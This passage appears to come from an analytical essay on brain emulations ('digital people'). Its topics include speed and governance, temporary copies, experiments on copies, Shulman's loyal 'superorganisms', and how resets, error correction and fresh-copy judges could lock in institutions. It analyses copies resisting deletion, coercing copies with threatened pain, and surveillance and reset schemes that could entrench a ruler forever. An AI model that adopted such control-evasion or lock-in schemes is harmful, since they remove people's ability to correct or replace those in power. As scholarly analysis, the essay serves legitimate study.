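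A politician who wants a 90 percent chance that her government will survive for 40 years needs one stable enough to last 380 years on average, if the risk of collapse is the same every year. If her population runs 1,000 times faster than biological humans, those 380 years contain 380,000 subjective years of plots, new ideologies and inventions. Not all dangers would speed up that much. If a tenth of the process of starting a war is moving soldiers and building weapons, which still happen at the usual pace, the waiting-time formula implies that wars could come about 10 times as often rather than 1,000 times. Her government would still have to withstand as many wars in 380 years as it would normally face in about 3,800.

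Finnveden and his co-authors add that much of the cost of stability may be fixed. Once governments have paid to enforce treaties centrally and constantly check important AI systems, making the arrangement last much longer might be cheap. Medical advances that lengthened human lives would further strengthen the motive for stability. But they acknowledge that other costs might rise as the arrangement became more stable.

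The argument explains well why frightened leaders would want decades of stability. It is weaker as a forecast of stability lasting millions of years, because a leader who wants to die peacefully in office has no selfish reason to secure stability after that. Stability would last that long only if extending it took almost no extra effort or resources, or if leaders cared about the distant future.

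Hanson objects to strong controls on digital minds. He expects humans to impose them, at least for a while, out of hostility and fear. In Overcoming Bias, he warns that this could amount to slavery and end badly for humans if the digital people revolted. He would let digital people's values change about as much as biological humans' values would have changed in a world without digital people, even if the change happens sooner. But under this proposal, someone with 40 years left to live could experience up to 40,000 years' worth of cultural change instead of the usual 40. She might reasonably object, even if her distant descendants would have changed just as much.

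### Common clocks, waiting periods and fast delegates

Less drastic measures might give humans enough protection, and the simplest would be a speed limit. If digital people had to run at human speed, elections and contracts could work much as they do now. The economy would lose little output in work that can be divided among more people, because the same hardware could run more of them at the slower speed. It would lose more in work that has to be done in sequence, so a country that broke the rule could design a decisive weapon in days while its rivals took decades.

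Inspectors would also struggle to enforce the limit. A thousand people running at a thousand times human speed need about as many chips as a million people at human speed, so inspectors could not identify cheaters by counting chips or measuring electricity use. They would have to examine the running software. Hanson sees a similar problem with elections. He thinks one vote per digital person would work badly, presumably because anyone could gain votes by making copies. Weighting votes by speed seems feasible to him but would require intrusive monitoring. It would also give a voter running at a thousand times human speed a thousand times as much weight as a biological human.

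A government could instead let people live at any speed and put only its official decisions on a shared calendar. But no single election schedule would suit everyone. If elections were held every four calendar years, a citizen running a thousand times faster than biological humans would wait 4,000 subjective years to remove a bad government. If they were held every four of her subjective years, biological humans would have to vote every 35 hours. Separate assemblies with separate calendars would avoid this, provided that each could block changes affecting its own members.

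Waiting periods are more promising for decisions with physical consequences. A rule that new power stations need a month's notice adds little to a project that takes two years, and it gives humans time to object. Digital people who wanted to change the furniture in a virtual office would experience the same month as more than 80 years, but humans would have no reason to demand notice of that. The difficult cases are fast actions that harm people outside the virtual world, such as a cyberattack or a run on a bank. A legal waiting period doesn't stop an attacker, and it could prevent defenders from responding quickly enough.

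Humans could also appoint digital delegates who run as fast as the digital people they deal with. If running a delegate at human speed cost $10,000 a year, running one a thousand times faster would cost $10 million a year, which a country could afford but most individuals could not. The delegate could answer a proposal immediately and summarise it for the voters later. But if the voters checked on her once a week, she would live through 19 subjective years between reviews, mostly among other fast people, and might come to share their interests. Replacing her every week would limit this, but each new delegate would have to learn what had happened in the previous 19 years.

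Voters would also have to decide how much she could do without asking them. Waiting for their approval would make her nearly as slow as they are, but acting without it would let her keep her speed advantage over them. Hanson thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among digital people because leaders can run faster than those they govern.

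## Short-lived copies, experiments on copies and teams of copies

A short-lived copy, such as a delegate whom voters replace every week, is a digital person who splits off from someone to do one job and then ends or retires. Hanson calls such copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work in an emulation economy. A spur starts in the morning of a working day, often needs only a subjective hour for her task, and has ended or retired by the evening.

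### What a short-lived copy saves

Ruth works eight hours a day, but someone has to pay to run her on a computer for all 24. A copy who starts rested, works for an hour and then ends never needs to sleep, so an hour of the copy's work costs a third as much as an hour of Ruth's. If Ruth worked 12 hours a day, which Hanson thinks is plausible for emulations, the copy's work would cost half as much as hers. These figures fit his estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three.

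The saving shrinks if the copy needs a briefing. If she spends 20 minutes of her hour reading the file and writing notes for whoever comes next, her work costs half as much as that of a Ruth who works eight-hour days, and if she spends 40 minutes, it costs the same. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests briefing one copy, saving her state and starting all the others from there. An employer could also save Ruth's state regularly and start each copy from the moment when she was sharpest. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. But Ruth learns nothing from claims that her copies settle, so if she delegated everything for ten years, she would be no better at the job than when she began.

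Short-lived copies can also keep secrets, which makes them useful in politics. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed virtual room that sends out only one bit of information. Suppose a minister wants money for a defence project but can't publish her reasons. She and a sceptical member of parliament each put a copy in the safe. The minister's copy explains the secret, the sceptic's copy sends out a yes or a no, and then both copies end. A copy of a police officer could also search someone's private files and report only crimes. This might make citizens more willing to accept surveillance, provided they trust whoever runs the computer.

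### Why the copy might refuse

In Karnofsky's sketch, the temporary copy in the hotel room protests, "I didn't want to BE the copy!" She has the same values as the person who agreed to the plan the day before, but she now knows that she is the copy.

Before the split, Ruth can expect to wake up either at home, with half her report done, or in the hotel room, with a day's work ahead and no life after it. If she treats these as equally likely, the plan is worth it when the benefit to one Ruth is greater than the loss to the other. The Ruth who wakes in the hotel room bears the loss and gets none of the benefit, unless she regards the other Ruth's future as her own. More copies make the gamble worse, since with 99 of them Ruth would expect to wake up as a copy 99 times in 100. But if she thinks she survives as long as any Ruth does, the number of copies doesn't matter.

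The original in the sketch takes that second view. She says the copy will go to sleep and carry on with her life tomorrow, having lost only one day's memories. In 1994, Hanson compared this to forgetting a party after drinking too much. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As Shulman points out, the survey didn't cover copies who exist at the same time, so it is only indirect evidence about what a copy in a hotel room would think.

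Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, objects that copies who resist being ended could be a huge source of conflict, but concedes that a copy with only enough computing time for her task would have little chance to rebel. She could still refuse to work, in which case Karnofsky would offer her retirement at a slower speed, or let her stay at normal speed on condition that neither she nor the original ever makes a temporary copy again.

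Copies would probably refuse less often over time. Karnofsky notes that a digital person can examine her own state of mind to predict whether her copy will cooperate. Employers would also make more copies of people who don't mind ending, and Hanson expected in 1994 that such people would come to predominate. Whether ending a willing copy still wrongs her is a separate question.

### Training many and keeping the best

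An employer who needs one excellent claims inspector could train a hundred copies of Ruth, test them all and copy only the best. Hanson expects employers to want trainees to vary a lot and finished workers to vary very little. Trainers would therefore try unusual methods, because a disastrous result loses them only one trainee, while a brilliant trainee can be copied to make every later worker.

The next table shows how much this might gain. It assumes that the copies' output after a year's training follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent, and that running each trainee costs $10,000. The last column assumes a correlation of only 0.5 between test results and later output.

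| Copies trained | Cost | Advantage of the best copy over the average | Advantage if the test is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| 100 | $1 million | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| 10,000 | $100 million | 19.3% | 9.6% |

Larger groups soon stop being worth the money, so repeating the process is better. Six rounds of 100 copies, with each round starting from the previous winner, would cost $6 million and double output. With the unreliable test, output would rise by 44 percent. If the employer then made 100,000 copies of the final winner, the training would cost $60 per worker. This is why Shulman thinks cumulative improvement matters more than the one-time saving from short-lived copies. But these gains require each round to produce as much new variation as the last, and people presumably reach a limit to how well they can inspect claims.

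Shulman would also try altering the emulation itself to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes. He expects most of these changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and says researchers would need to be able to delete the failures. A company that refused to delete them would fall behind competitors that did.

Employers could also use test results to coerce copies. Econlib (2016) describes an employer who gives a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives to see how much they can do, and then threatens all later copies with terrible pain if they do less. Hanson writes in his summary of *The Age of Em* that slavery is possible but that low wages would remove most of the profit. Even with low wages, employers would still have a motive to threaten workers, because a frightened worker who does more costs no more to run. A ruler could test copies of a general in the same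 way to find the most obedient version.

### Copies as experimental controls

To find out whether meditation makes people happier, researchers can compare people who meditate with people who don't, but the two groups differ in many other ways. They can instead assign people at random, but then they need a lot of volunteers. Karnofsky thinks this difficulty may be the fundamental reason social science is so hard to learn from. A digital person could make a copy who meditated for several years, perhaps at high speed, and see how the two differed at the end.

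Let Yᵢ(1) be person i's happiness score if she meditates and Yᵢ(0) her score if she doesn't. Then:

effect on person i = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

A biological person can supply only one of these numbers, but two copies can supply both, apart from differences due to luck. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, meditation adds 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 from person to person, and luck adds random variation to every score with a standard deviation of 2. To estimate the average effect with a standard error of half a point, a randomised trial would need about 1,700 volunteers. An experiment on pairs of copies would need only 48, because the large differences between people cancel out within each pair.

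Copying doesn't remove the effect of luck. With one pair, luck would typically separate the two Ruths by nearly 3 points, more than the effect she wants to measure. With 25 copies on each side, it would typically separate the two averages by only about 0.6. Luck probably matters more in longer experiments, since one copy might meet her future husband in the second week. Copying also can't remove the effect of expectations, because the meditating copy knows she is meditating and may feel better because she expects to.

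Even a perfect result for Ruth might not apply to anyone else. Studies meant to apply to biological humans would still need to include many people. Digital people might need fewer participants if, as Hanson expects, most wages go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. A study with one volunteer from each clan would then cover most of the workforce, though copies who had lived apart for decades might respond differently.

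Experiments on individuals also reveal little about whole societies. Karnofsky suggests paying New Yorkers to make copies who move to Chicago. Afterwards, any copy who regretted the move could choose to replace itself with a new copy of the one who stayed. This would show how moving affects a person when Chicago stays much the same, but not what would happen to rents if a million people moved. To find that out, researchers would need to copy the whole city, with the consent of everyone in it, and to do so several times if chance could make the copies turn out differently.

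Consent is a problem even with a single copy, because Ruth agrees to the experiment but her copy has to live through it. If copies who hate meditation are free to quit, the results from those who remain will make meditation look better than it is. Forcing the others to stay would reduce this bias, but they would have to endure something they hate. Karnofsky warns that without strong protection for informed consent, such experiments could allow an enormous amount of abuse.

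Short experiments avoid most of these difficulties. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a person has copies of herself hear the same argument from speakers of apparently different races or sexes, and checks whether the copies reach different conclusions. The copies have only minutes to drift apart, and the result concerns her alone. He thinks some people would have to take such tests because others would ask for proof that they are unbiased. An employer might ask this of a hiring manager.

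Experiments on copies would raise productivity mainly by finding better ways to teach and organise people. The experiments could also be a powerful political tool. A party with copies of a few thousand voters could try a thousand versions of a speech on each of them, and a government could test threats the same way.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman goes further and argues that families of copies might come to act as one organism. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to social insects.

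Shulman's argument starts with the savings from deleting copies freely, which a group gets in full only if its members don't resist. Suppose wages have fallen to subsistence, and an hour of Ruth's work earns $1. Members of a family more willing to be deleted each produce $1.10 an hour on the same hardware. They can bid the price of computing above $1, and Ruth can no longer afford to run. A small advantage therefore lets the willing family take over the market. A government could forbid this, but Shulman thinks another country would allow it and quickly become much richer and stronger. He assumes economies might double in weeks. If physical limits slowed growth, governments would have more time to agree on a common rule.

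Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90 percent chance of death, whereas a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace once it had built new computers. In 1994, Hanson saw no clear military consequences, arguing that soldiers with backups are just cheap labour and don't determine whether attack is easier than defence. Both could be right, since being willing to accept casualties doesn't ensure that an attack will succeed.

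To get loyal members, a group could put copies of one saved person through staged situations and examine their software. It would then run as many copies of her as it needed, each too briefly for experience to change her. Shulman thinks some people alive today would be suitable. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take over her commitments.

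In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that people can cooperate without sharing values, and that sharing them has large drawbacks. Species and human organisations achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. Copies who adapt to different jobs may also change their values, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single version of Ruth avoids these problems, but that version may do every job worse than a specialist would.

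Hanson also thinks ordinary contracts would provide most of the gains. Before the split, Ruth could agree that her copy will start with a certain sum and end when the copy can no longer pay for computing time. The copy would have to accept the deal peacefully but wouldn't have to be devoted to a superorganism. Hanson concedes that workers copied from one highly trained person would cooperate somewhat better than others.

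His reply is convincing about most ordinary work, where courts can enforce contracts and specialists are valuable, but it is weaker where no court has power. Shulman gives the example of piracy. Someone who steals a copy of a highly trained worker could make millions more copies, but a copy loyal to her family might refuse to work for the thief. An army or police force also needs innovation less than a company does, so it loses less by using only one version of a person.

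### When copies want the same thing

A reader of Hanson's reply made a different objection, that superorganisms need particular values, not just shared ones. Copies who all believe that the individual comes first share a value but still don't cooperate. Ruth's copies could end up competing because they would all love the same husband and want the same flat. Hanson wrote in 1994 that some families of copies might be very loyal while others might "fight constantly". He also expected a copy with a million siblings to try hard to be different from them, including in her values.

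*AGI and Lock-in* makes the related point that most humans will always have some other desires, such as survival, status or sexuality. This is a good reason to think that copies of a randomly chosen person would make a poor superorganism. It is a weaker objection to copying the best candidate, because a group needs only one suitable person and can test her thoroughly before copying her. Tests might still miss ambitions that appear only when she has real power. Briefing several copies differently and letting them vote would catch a random change in one of them, but not a flaw they all share.

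Even an imperfectly loyal team could be politically powerful. Shulman suggests that copies of one trusted person could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, with as many as one officer for every other resident. They could protect a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Hanson's clans are less united, but he still expects them to favour their own members more than families do today, and thinks that shifting coalitions of clans might dominate politics.

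Shulman also hopes copies could help rival countries trust each other. Each country would contribute copies to joint teams that inspected everyone for forbidden weapons. The inspectors could send only short public messages and would regularly return to a saved state, so they couldn't carry military secrets home. To prevent tampering, they would run inside a program whose code anyone could read. But each country would also have to be sure that the computer was running this program and not an altered version.

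## Resets, backups and control of the environment

If someone altered the program that inspectors ran on, the inspectors would see and remember only what that person wanted. The argument's fourth premise extends this to a whole society, holding that someone who fully controlled a virtual environment could remove the ordinary causes of social change, such as the deaths of rulers and the revolts of their subjects.

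### Stability and lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* calls an institution very stable if it has a very high probability of lasting for a very long time. This is the probability that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, without being able to predict chance events such as the weather. An institution can also be stable against some things and not others. For example, a constitution that only a referendum can change might be stable against attempts by generals to change it, but not against attempts by voters.

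Lock-in is a change that makes an important but uncertain feature of the long-run future very likely to turn out one particular way. Suppose three parties each have a one-in-three chance of governing a digital town in the long run. If one of them rewrites the town's software and raises its chance to 99 percent, the rewrite has locked in that party's rule. Human extinction is also a lock-in, although no institution survives it.

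In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this definition because it depends on who counts as able to make a change. For example, a founder might fill a town with people who adore its constitution and then let them amend it by simple majority. They could change it at any time but almost certainly never will. The constitution is locked in by the probability definition, but it is hard to say whether it is by Ord's.

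Finnveden and his co-authors admit that the probability definition has a weakness too. It treats a ruler who hastily freezes her first idea of a good society the same as a society that has reflected for thousands of years and is now unlikely to change its views. But it suits digital people better, because whoever controls a server may be able to influence what the inhabitants want as well as what they can do.

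### Why regimes have ended so far

Many past rulers would have liked to keep their societies unchanged. The table lists the main reasons they failed, other than attack by outsiders. It draws on *AGI and Lock-in* and Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"*.

| Cause of change | What digital life could alter | What might still cause change |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | Leaders need not age, and backups survive assassination | Rivals who no longer expect to outlive the leader |
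| New generations | Nobody has to be replaced | Some people making more copies than others |
| Weak control | The server's owner can record and block actions | Plans that look innocent |
| Natural shocks | Digital people need no harvests, and backups can sit at many sites | A disaster that reaches every site |
| The wish to improve things | Fewer improvements may remain | Disagreement about what counts as better |
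| New technology | Invention may eventually run out | Everything people invent before then |
| Rebellion | Loyal copies can replace soldiers and officials | Loyal copies who change their minds |

Ageing is the cause of political change that digital life removes most directly, but researchers disagree about how much it matters. Bryan Caplan, whom *AGI and Lock-in* cites, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Anders Sandberg's work, which he described in a 2018 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests a smaller effect. He used databases of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects the risk of losing power, and modelled a world where rulers don't age. In that world, the average dictator, who now rules for about 12 years, would rule for about four years longer. Most dictators lose power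 to the people around them, and few die at home in bed. Sandberg's figure is preliminary, as *AGI and Lock-in* still described the full results as forthcoming in 2023.

Even when a dictator dies in office, the regime usually continues. *When Dictators Die* (2016) found that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older and predicted that most of their regimes would survive their deaths. According to an explanation quoted in ScienceBlog, a ruler who lasts until a natural death has kept the loyalty of his followers, and they have good reason to agree on a successor who will protect their privileges. This is compatible with Caplan's view, since a party can stay in power while its next leader changes its policies. A ruler who wants her ideology to last would want the party to keep both its power and its policies.

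Ending ageing could also make some regimes less stable. According to *Alternation through Death*, rivals of an old dictator can wait for him to die instead of fighting, so the risk of conflict should fall as he gets older. Rivals of a dictator who didn't age would lose that option and have more reason to fight.

If rulers lasted 16 years on average and all faced the same risk of losing power every year, a ruler's chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than one in 10^27. But if 2 percent of rulers faced a risk of only one in a thousand per year, more than a third of that group would last a thousand years. Something other than ageing therefore probably prevents most rulers from locking in their power, but ageing might stop the few who have dealt with every other threat.

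Generational change, which Karnofsky considers a big source of change so far, may matter more. A digital town that had used up its computing power would not need to add anyone. But copying can change a population much faster than births, so a town that wanted to keep the same mix of people would have to ration copies. It might also have to replace experienced workers with younger saved versions if, as Hanson expects, minds become inflexible after a few subjective centuries.

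New technology has changed values in the past. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that farming brought people into larger groups and made them more accepting of hierarchy, and that the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end once people had invented every major technology, and a powerful enough government could stop them earlier by banning research.

The wish to improve things is different because it is a reason not to want lock-in at all. Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* that this protection may not last, since an open society keeps getting chances to choose lock-in and may never get out once it does. If the chance of choosing it is 1 percent per century, the total chance over 10,000 years is 63 percent. If the chance starts at 1 percent but halves each century, the total never exceeds 2 percent. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a society where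 lock-in had become permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something about itself.

### Controlling what people can do

Whoever controls a virtual town can make an action impossible instead of punishing it afterwards. The program could block punches, for example, or letters from a banned party.

Watching everyone would also take fairly little storage. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a record of one lifetime fits into 25 terabytes. At that size, records of 10,000 lives would take up 250 petabytes, about as much as the saved states of 60 emulations.

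Someone would still have to read the records, and Karnofsky suggests that powerful people could use many copies of themselves to do it. One full-time watcher per inhabitant would double the number of minds the town had to run, but watchers could check a random 1 percent of conversations instead. That would give them a 95 percent chance of hearing part of a plot that needed 300 conversations, though they would almost always miss a plot that needed only one.

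Controlling people's surroundings is still less powerful than controlling their minds. A program can stop Ruth from hitting the mayor, but it can't make her answer her email. If the whole town went on strike, the mayor would have to persuade, threaten, replace or alter the strikers. Plotters could also hide their plans in talk about the weather. The same server would store their minds, but to find a plan there, the mayor would need to know how a brain represents one. An engineer could emulate a brain without knowing that.

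### How a reset works

A reset returns a mind or a whole environment to an earlier saved state. Besides the saved state, it needs a trigger that determines when to act and a controller that the reset does not affect. If the reset also restored the controller, it would erase the controller's record that anything had gone wrong.

Karnofsky imagines a digital community whose government turns authoritarian and repeals the laws protecting basic rights. The head of the government wants to stay in power forever, so she reprograms the environment or has robots alter the server so that whenever someone is about to replace her, the program blocks the action or resets the community.

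Suppose the community is a town of 10,000 people, the head of government is its mayor, and the saved state is from year 10. In year 50, the council votes to remove her. The program stops the town, discards the last 40 years and loads the saved state. Everyone is again as they were in year 10, including the mayor, who no longer remembers those 40 years. If she wanted to remember them, she would have to exempt herself from the reset, and then her own opinions could change over the centuries.

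Writing the trigger would be difficult. A program can easily check whether the mayor still has her title, but she might keep the title while her chief of staff made all the decisions. Karnofsky also mentions a trigger based on which religion is dominant, but people might keep a religion's name and gradually change its beliefs. A broader trigger would catch more of these cases, but it would also respond to more harmless events. If the program checked for a coup every day and raised a false alarm once in 10,000 days, it would reset the town for no reason about every 27 years. The mayor could have a trusted person judge the doubtful cases, but that person would need to stay loyal and understand how the town had changed.

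A reset also doesn't remove whatever caused the problem. If nothing in the program is random, the same state and the same inputs always lead to the same future. The town would return to year 10, live through the same 40 years and vote to remove the mayor again. In a billion years, it would repeat this stable cycle 25 million times.

To end the loop, the controller has to change something. It could delete the councillor who organised the vote, forbid councils from meeting, or vary the weather and other chance events. If the council still removed the mayor in 90 percent of the varied runs, the controller would need ten tries on average to get a run in which she was still in office in year 50. The controller could then save that state and continue from there.

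Saving the town more often would waste less time. If the risk of a coup were 2 percent a year and the program saved the town every year, rerunning the failed years would add only about 2 percent to the computing required. But a version saved just before a coup would already contain the plotters. If they succeeded in 99 of every 100 reruns, the controller would need 100 tries on average. Returning to a version from before the plot might work better, but it would erase more of what the mayor wanted to keep.

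Resets are also awkward for a town that deals with the outside world. If Ruth works for an insurance firm, her clients will remember 40 years of emails that she no longer does. The controller would have to cut the town off, simulate its clients or tell the inhabitants what had happened. If they learned that they had once voted to remove the mayor, they might think of doing it again. Full resets therefore suit isolated communities best, while a trading town would have to rely more on blocking particular actions.

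In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson criticises Karnofsky for seeing a substantial chance that totalitarian governments could use virtual environments to keep power for tens of billions of years. A reset could work for that long only if the saved state and the program that loads it also lasted.

### Correcting random errors

Random damage would slowly corrupt a saved mind. Digital error correction prevents this by storing or computing information redundantly, so the computer can detect and undo errors. In the simplest method, the computer keeps several copies, compares them regularly and overwrites any that differ from the majority.

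Suppose the information is a single yes-or-no value, such as whether the council may remove the mayor. Each copy has a chance p of one in a thousand of going wrong in a given year, and the computer compares the copies once a year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year, which has a probability of:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three must fail together, which happens about once in a hundred million years. The next table extends this to a billion yearly checks.

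| Copies | Chance that the majority fails in one year | Expected failures in a billion years | Chance of no failure in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 3,000 | Practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 0.035 | 97% |
| 9 | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.00013 | 99.99% |

Each additional pair of copies makes failure roughly 300 times rarer, so extreme reliability requires few copies. The same method works for computation. Several machines can perform each step and pass on the most common result, and *AGI and Lock-in* notes that the number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For long files, some error-correcting codes need much less extra storage than plain copying.

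The regular comparisons are essential. If the computer compared seven copies only once every thousand years, the majority would be wrong about three times in four.

A saved mind contains far more than one value, but real memory is also far more reliable than in this example. A calculation linked from *AGI and Lock-in*, based on the error rate of ordinary computer memory, gives a petabyte of data a 99.99 percent chance of surviving intact for a billion years if the computer stores every bit five times and corrects errors daily. Keeping the data at five sites, to protect against earthquakes and technicians' mistakes, brings the total to 25 copies. An emulation's state might take up about 4 petabytes, so protecting it this way would take 100 petabytes. A ruler could hardly store everything this way, but she could protect her most important laws and advisers. She would also need an economy that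 could supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware for a billion years.

All these figures depend on errors being independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy on it, so the copies need to be far apart. Distance doesn't help if the repair program itself has a fault, or if a hacker can use it to change every copy at once. For a 99 percent chance of avoiding any such event for a billion years, the yearly risk would have to be below one in 100 billion, however many copies there were. Nobody could know in advance that a program was that reliable. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that large failures are usually noticeable and that an institution can repair one site from the others. Their argument is good for earthquakes but weaker for a fault that spreads to every site before anyone notices it.

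### Why perfect storage does not stop drift

Error correction ensures that a computer runs Ruth's mind correctly, but she can still change her opinions. Suppose the mayor appoints Ruth as guardian of the constitution because Ruth thinks elections are dangerous. Five machines run her in parallel, and on each one she reads the same history of elections, finds it persuasive and changes her mind. The five machines still agree, so the computer detects no error and protects her changed mind from corruption just as it protected the original.

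This is value drift, in which the goals of a mind or an institution change gradually without anyone deciding that they should. *AGI and Lock-in* lists four causes of it in humans: ageing, social pressure, physical conditions such as hunger, and new information or arguments. In a virtual environment, a controller could remove hunger and physical ageing and choose Ruth's companions carefully. But the controller could not shut out all new information, because a guardian who learned nothing could not apply the constitution to new situations.

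Finnveden and his co-authors explain why learning is risky. A person who pursues a goal in a changing world has to learn new facts and habits, and this can change their values too, because human values seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought. The meaning of a goal can also change while the person remains loyal to it. For example, the constitution might say that only founding citizens may hold office. If a founder copies themselves, one guardian might count the copy as a founding citizen and another might not, and both could sincerely claim to follow the original rule.

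### Fresh judges, votes and supervisors

Since individuals may drift, an institution can try to give less power to those who have changed most. *AGI and Lock-in* describes several ways to do this, mostly for AI systems, but an unscrupulous ruler could use the same methods on digital people.

The town could keep a saved copy of its founder and restart her from it whenever an important dispute arose. She would hear the facts, give a ruling and then be shut down or retire. This preserves far more of her values than a written law could. Finnveden and his co-authors use the Bible as an example, since nobody can ask its authors about the moral problems raised by new technology. The founder could answer questions about situations she had never imagined, and her values would have had little time to change.

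Her ruling might still depend on who briefed her. To reduce this risk, the town could start several copies of her, tell them the facts in different orders and let them discuss the case. Some of them could also advise on what the others should hear. If each of 11 copies had an independent 5 percent chance of being misled by her briefing, a majority would be misled about six times in a million.

Some jobs need years of experience, so a fresh copy couldn't replace an engineer who has spent 20 years on the town's power supply. The town could have less experienced versions of her approve each new design. They might not know whether a design was the best, but they could reject one that included a switch letting her turn off the server. Very clever sabotage might still look harmless to them because they lack her experience.

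The town could also test the engineer by putting a copy of her through simulated emergencies, or by having thousands of copies talk to different interviewers. It could not easily test how she would behave after another 20 years in the job, because the test would have to simulate those 20 years.

Supervisors need a standard for telling drift from ordinary learning, and *AGI and Lock-in* proposes three signs of drift:

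- The experienced version's wishes clearly contradict the values that the original version stated.
- A less experienced version hears an honest summary of the new view and concludes that it breaks a rule she never wanted broken.
- The conclusion depends on something that the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

If each office interpreted the founder's wishes for itself, the offices might gradually develop different values and come into conflict. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore tend to favour central interpretation for complicated goals. Officials would then only need to understand the central judges' rulings and want to follow them. A single panel of judges would be a tempting target, so the town might use several panels and settle their disagreements before announcing a ruling.

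The most drastic method is to block ideas that cause trouble. If an argument repeatedly turned loyal judges against the constitution, the town could build a simple filter to recognise it and keep it from everyone else. Some judges would have to hear the argument before anyone knew it was dangerous, but the town could reset them afterwards.

Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution using these methods could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. They are less certain of this than they are that it could preserve information, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Their caution seems right. Fresh copies and votes should work well against gradual or random changes, but if a good argument would persuade every well-informed judge, the only reliable protection is to keep the judges from hearing it.

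### The price in lost learning

Fresh judges become less useful as the world moves away from the one they remember. Suppose the founder needs one day of briefing for every ten years since her state was saved. After a century, she needs ten days before she can hear a case. After 10,000 years, she needs 1,000 days, or nearly three years. If she ran at 1,000 times normal speed, the briefing would take a single calendar day, so people in the town would hardly notice the delay. But she would still experience nearly three years of briefing, and her values could drift during that time.

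The town could shorten the briefings by limiting new technology, discouraging philosophy and eventually stopping all social change. *AGI and Lock-in* argues with particular confidence that a civilisation willing to stagnate could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. But the sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, and a society that stopped inventing too early might be unable to leave.

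Moral learning would suffer too. A judge saved in 1700 might consider slavery normal, while a later version of him might come to oppose it after hearing from people who had been enslaved. The original, reading a summary of the new view, might conclude that his successor had been corrupted and vote to reset him. A society that used this test would protect its original values from good arguments as well as bad ones. If careful reflection eventually leads everyone to similar values, as Finnveden and his co-authors think possible, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different values.

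A controller could try to save some of what people learned before a reset. The mayor might keep 40 years of engineering designs and give them to the town when it restarted in year 10. But these new inputs would change what happened next. A better radio, for example, might make it easier to organise against her.

Rulers could accept these drawbacks in stages. They could begin by making their government secure for a few decades and use that time to improve their methods. A group unsure of its values could keep most questions open at first and gradually become less willing to reconsider them. Citizens might then have no single moment when they could see that lock-in was happening.

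### Protecting democracy and basic rights

The same tools could protect people from rulers. Karnofsky suggests that a virtual environment could prevent any dictator from gaining power, or guarantee certain human rights permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it could be good to have institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes and moral reflection.

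Some rights would be fairly easy to build into an environment. The program could block severe pain signals, or give every inhabitant a command that moved her to another server. Anyone could check whether the command worked, but it would help an inhabitant only if another server accepted her.

Democracy is harder to define. A trigger set to go off after five years without an election would miss a rigged election. A term limit seems simpler, and there is some evidence that such rules matter. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. He argues that democratic institutions keep the average steady by replacing leaders regularly. Death now removes some leaders, but among ageless people those institutions would have to replace them all. They would also have to account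 for copying, or a president who had served two terms could be succeeded by her own copy.

When someone broke the rules, the program could restore the last lawful constitution and return control of the server to elected officials, without resetting the whole town or altering anyone's memories. A full reset would erase years of the citizens' lives to protect their rights, and might itself wrong them. But the milder response would leave the plotters in place, and they would remember why they had failed.

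Someone would also need authority to correct the program. If five courts each held one key and a change needed four keys, a dictator would have to capture four courts, but any two could block a necessary repair. Making changes too difficult would preserve mistakes. For example, a constitution written before copying became cheap might give every copy a vote, so the rich could buy elections by paying for copies. A rule that amendments must pass two votes held 20 years apart would let citizens fix this while preventing a temporary majority from abolishing elections. But a government that controlled everything people saw for 20 years might win both votes, so the protections would also have to cover news and private conversation.

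Whoever installs these protections needs full control of the server while doing so, and could secretly keep a way back in. Future inhabitants could reduce this risk by inspecting the program on computers they already trust and watching its installation before they move in.

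## Whether a locked-in society would last

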